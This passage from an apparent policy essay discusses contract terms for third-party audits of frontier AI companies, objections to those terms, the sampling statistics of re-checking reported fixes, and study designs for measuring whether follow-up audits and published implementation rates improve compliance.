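| Refusals | The company gives written reasons for each recommendation it rejects, and the auditor replies |
| Actions | Each accepted recommendation has a deadline, a budget and a named manager |
| Re-check | The auditor inspects all urgent actions and a random 20 of the others |
| Publication | Every six months the auditor publishes how many actions the company reported done and how many passed inspection |
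| Consequence | The company delays its next major release while an urgent action is overdue |

Companies might object that an outside body could send them an auditor who doesn't understand their systems or who also works for a rival. An approved list of auditors with minimum qualifications would address most of these concerns. Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. At a minimum, no firm should audit controls it helped to design. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so an honest audit could have put the consulting income at risk.

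The usual objection to fixed funding is that auditors who earn the same whatever they find may do as little as possible. Back-checks and pay for accuracy addressed this in Gujarat, and the same fund could pay for both. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers and an industry levy as possible funding sources, but found little evidence about which would work best. Desai worries that expensive audits would exclude smaller developers. A levy based on revenue would help, and $1 million for a level 2 audit is a modest sum for any of the accord's six signatories.

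A company can protect secrets without a veto over the report's conclusions, though security is a serious objection to giving up control entirely, since a careless auditor could publish a working attack. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, the board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, which is a useful limit. Edwards still expects redactions to be a political and commercial question. An arbitrator would at least take the final decision away from the company, which matters because companies do ask for changes, as OpenAI did when it asked METR to edit the passage on its risk criteria.

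Requiring a company to give written reasons for refusing a recommendation could make it less candid. Its lawyers may fear that a frank refusal will appear in a lawsuit, so they might approve only vague answers or advise the company to accept every recommendation. The contract could keep the full reasons confidential and let the auditor publish a short assessment of whether they were adequate. Vague answers would count as inadequate. A company that thinks a fix is too expensive should be able to give the auditor its cost estimate to check.

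A deadline can waste effort if it forces engineers to repair a model that the company is about to retire. The named manager could ask the auditor to accept an equivalent action on the next model. The auditor should then record the original action as "overtaken", so that the company can't count retiring a model as completing a repair. The manager also needs authority over the engineers and the budget to get the work done.

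If the auditor publishes implementation rates, staff may become guarded, companies may press for easier recommendations, and attackers could learn that a company has unfinished security work. The auditor can publish counts by priority without describing the flaws, and hold back the security figures for a few months. It can also report how many draft recommendations it dropped after the company objected. Readers could then distinguish a company that completed 40 demanding actions from one that negotiated its list down to 40 easy ones.

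Developers would resist the delayed-release term most. Suppose a delay would cost a company $50 million, and the auditor has a 20% chance of inspecting any given action. The expected cost of neglecting that action is $10 million, so the company should be willing to spend up to that amount on it. Under the proposed contract, the auditor inspects every urgent action, which raises the expected cost of neglecting one to as much as $50 million, far more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

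The company might refuse to sign. The threat is credible, since *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have sometimes released models late there or not at all. A developer would be especially reluctant to accept delays that its rivals did not face. The term would therefore work best if all six companies adopted it together, limited it to urgent actions and allowed a quick appeal. Governments could also encourage companies to sign by requiring audits before buying AI for health or defence, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

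Developers may instead ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting an audit, which could be a bad deal for the public if the audit is shallow. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, CDT warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. As with New York's employers, any legal protection should depend on completed repairs.

If a developer will not accept all eight terms, the most important to keep are probably having an outside party choose the auditor and the re-check. Without them, the published rates could be false, and nobody would know when a delay was due. A weaker consequence, such as a report to the board and the regulator, would still be useful if its facts were reliable.

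### How much does the auditor need to re-check?

A re-check can be useful without covering everything. Suppose a company has marked many actions as done, but 10% of them are not. Each action the auditor picks at random has a 90% chance of being genuinely complete, so the chance that all 20 in a sample are complete is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance of finding at least one false completion is therefore:

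1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the company had only 100 actions on its list, the chance would be slightly higher, about 90%, because each action the auditor found to be complete would raise the share of false completions among the rest. The table shows how the chance depends on the sample size and the share of false completions.

| Actions marked done but not done | Chance of finding one in a sample of 20 | Chance of finding one in a sample of 60 |
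|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 70% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% |

A clean sample does not prove that every action is complete. If 14% of the actions reported as complete were not, an auditor who checked 20 would still find no false reports about 5% of the time. A sample of 20 is enough to discourage widespread false reporting, but too small to catch a company that has neglected one or two actions. The auditor should therefore inspect every urgent action and sample only the others.

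The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises an unfinished action. If the company can pass off 40% of its false completions with convincing documents, the chance of catching at least one falls from 88% to 71%. To avoid this, the auditor should test the change directly, for example by triggering an alarm to see whether anyone responds. The company must not know in advance which 20 actions the auditor will choose.

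### What study could settle the question?

The simplest study would randomly give some companies a follow-up audit and leave the others to report their own progress. With six companies, this would tell us very little. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so if follow-up audits had no effect, the chosen three would still outperform all the others one time in 20. Even the best possible result would barely reach the usual standard of statistical evidence, and one unusual company could keep the study from reaching it.

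Researchers could learn much more from the same six companies by randomising which recommendations the auditor inspects. After each company accepted its list, they would pair recommendations of similar priority and difficulty and randomly choose one from each pair. They would tell the company that the auditor was certain to inspect the chosen one and that the company would report on the other itself. A separate team that didn't know which recommendations were in which group would inspect them all after six months, and again a year later to see whether the changes had lasted.

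If companies complete 60% of recommendations without a promised inspection and 80% with one, researchers would need about 80 recommendations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 27 per company, which is feasible. To detect a rise from 60% to 70%, they would need about 350 in each group, or more than 100 per company. These figures hold only if the recommendations are independent. Researchers would need more if the same few engineers were responsible for many of them.

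This design could still mislead if companies moved engineers from recommendations that won't be inspected to ones that will. Suppose this raised completion from 60% to 70% among recommendations due for inspection and lowered it from 60% to 50% among the rest. The study would show a gap of 20 percentage points, although the company had completed no more work overall. Researchers could check for this by varying the share of recommendations due for inspection from one audit to the next. If inspection leads companies to do more work overall, total completion should rise with that share.

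Testing the effect of publication needs a different design, because a company's reputation depends on its whole record. The six companies could start publishing their implementation rates in different quarters, in random order, and researchers would compare those that had started with those that had not. There are 720 possible orders, so a clear pattern would be less likely to arise by chance than if three companies were compared once with the other three. But the study would take well over a year, and companies might improve early in anticipation of their turn. A new law or a major incident could also affect some companies more than others.

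A regulator such as the ICO could run a larger trial with less prominent technology firms, randomly assigning 200 that had volunteered for an audit to receive a full re-check, publication of their implementation rates, both or neither. This would provide good evidence about consensual audits of technology firms in general. Applying the result to frontier developers would still require judgement, because they have more money, secrets and political influence than a typical recruitment software firm.

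Any of these studies would also need to measure an outcome other than completed actions. Serious AI incidents are too rare across six companies to serve as that measure, so researchers would have to use drills. They could time how long new testers take to defeat a safeguard, or send a false alarm at night and record how quickly someone halts the affected system. The six companies could write the drills and the random selection of recommendations into the contracts for their first audits under the accord.
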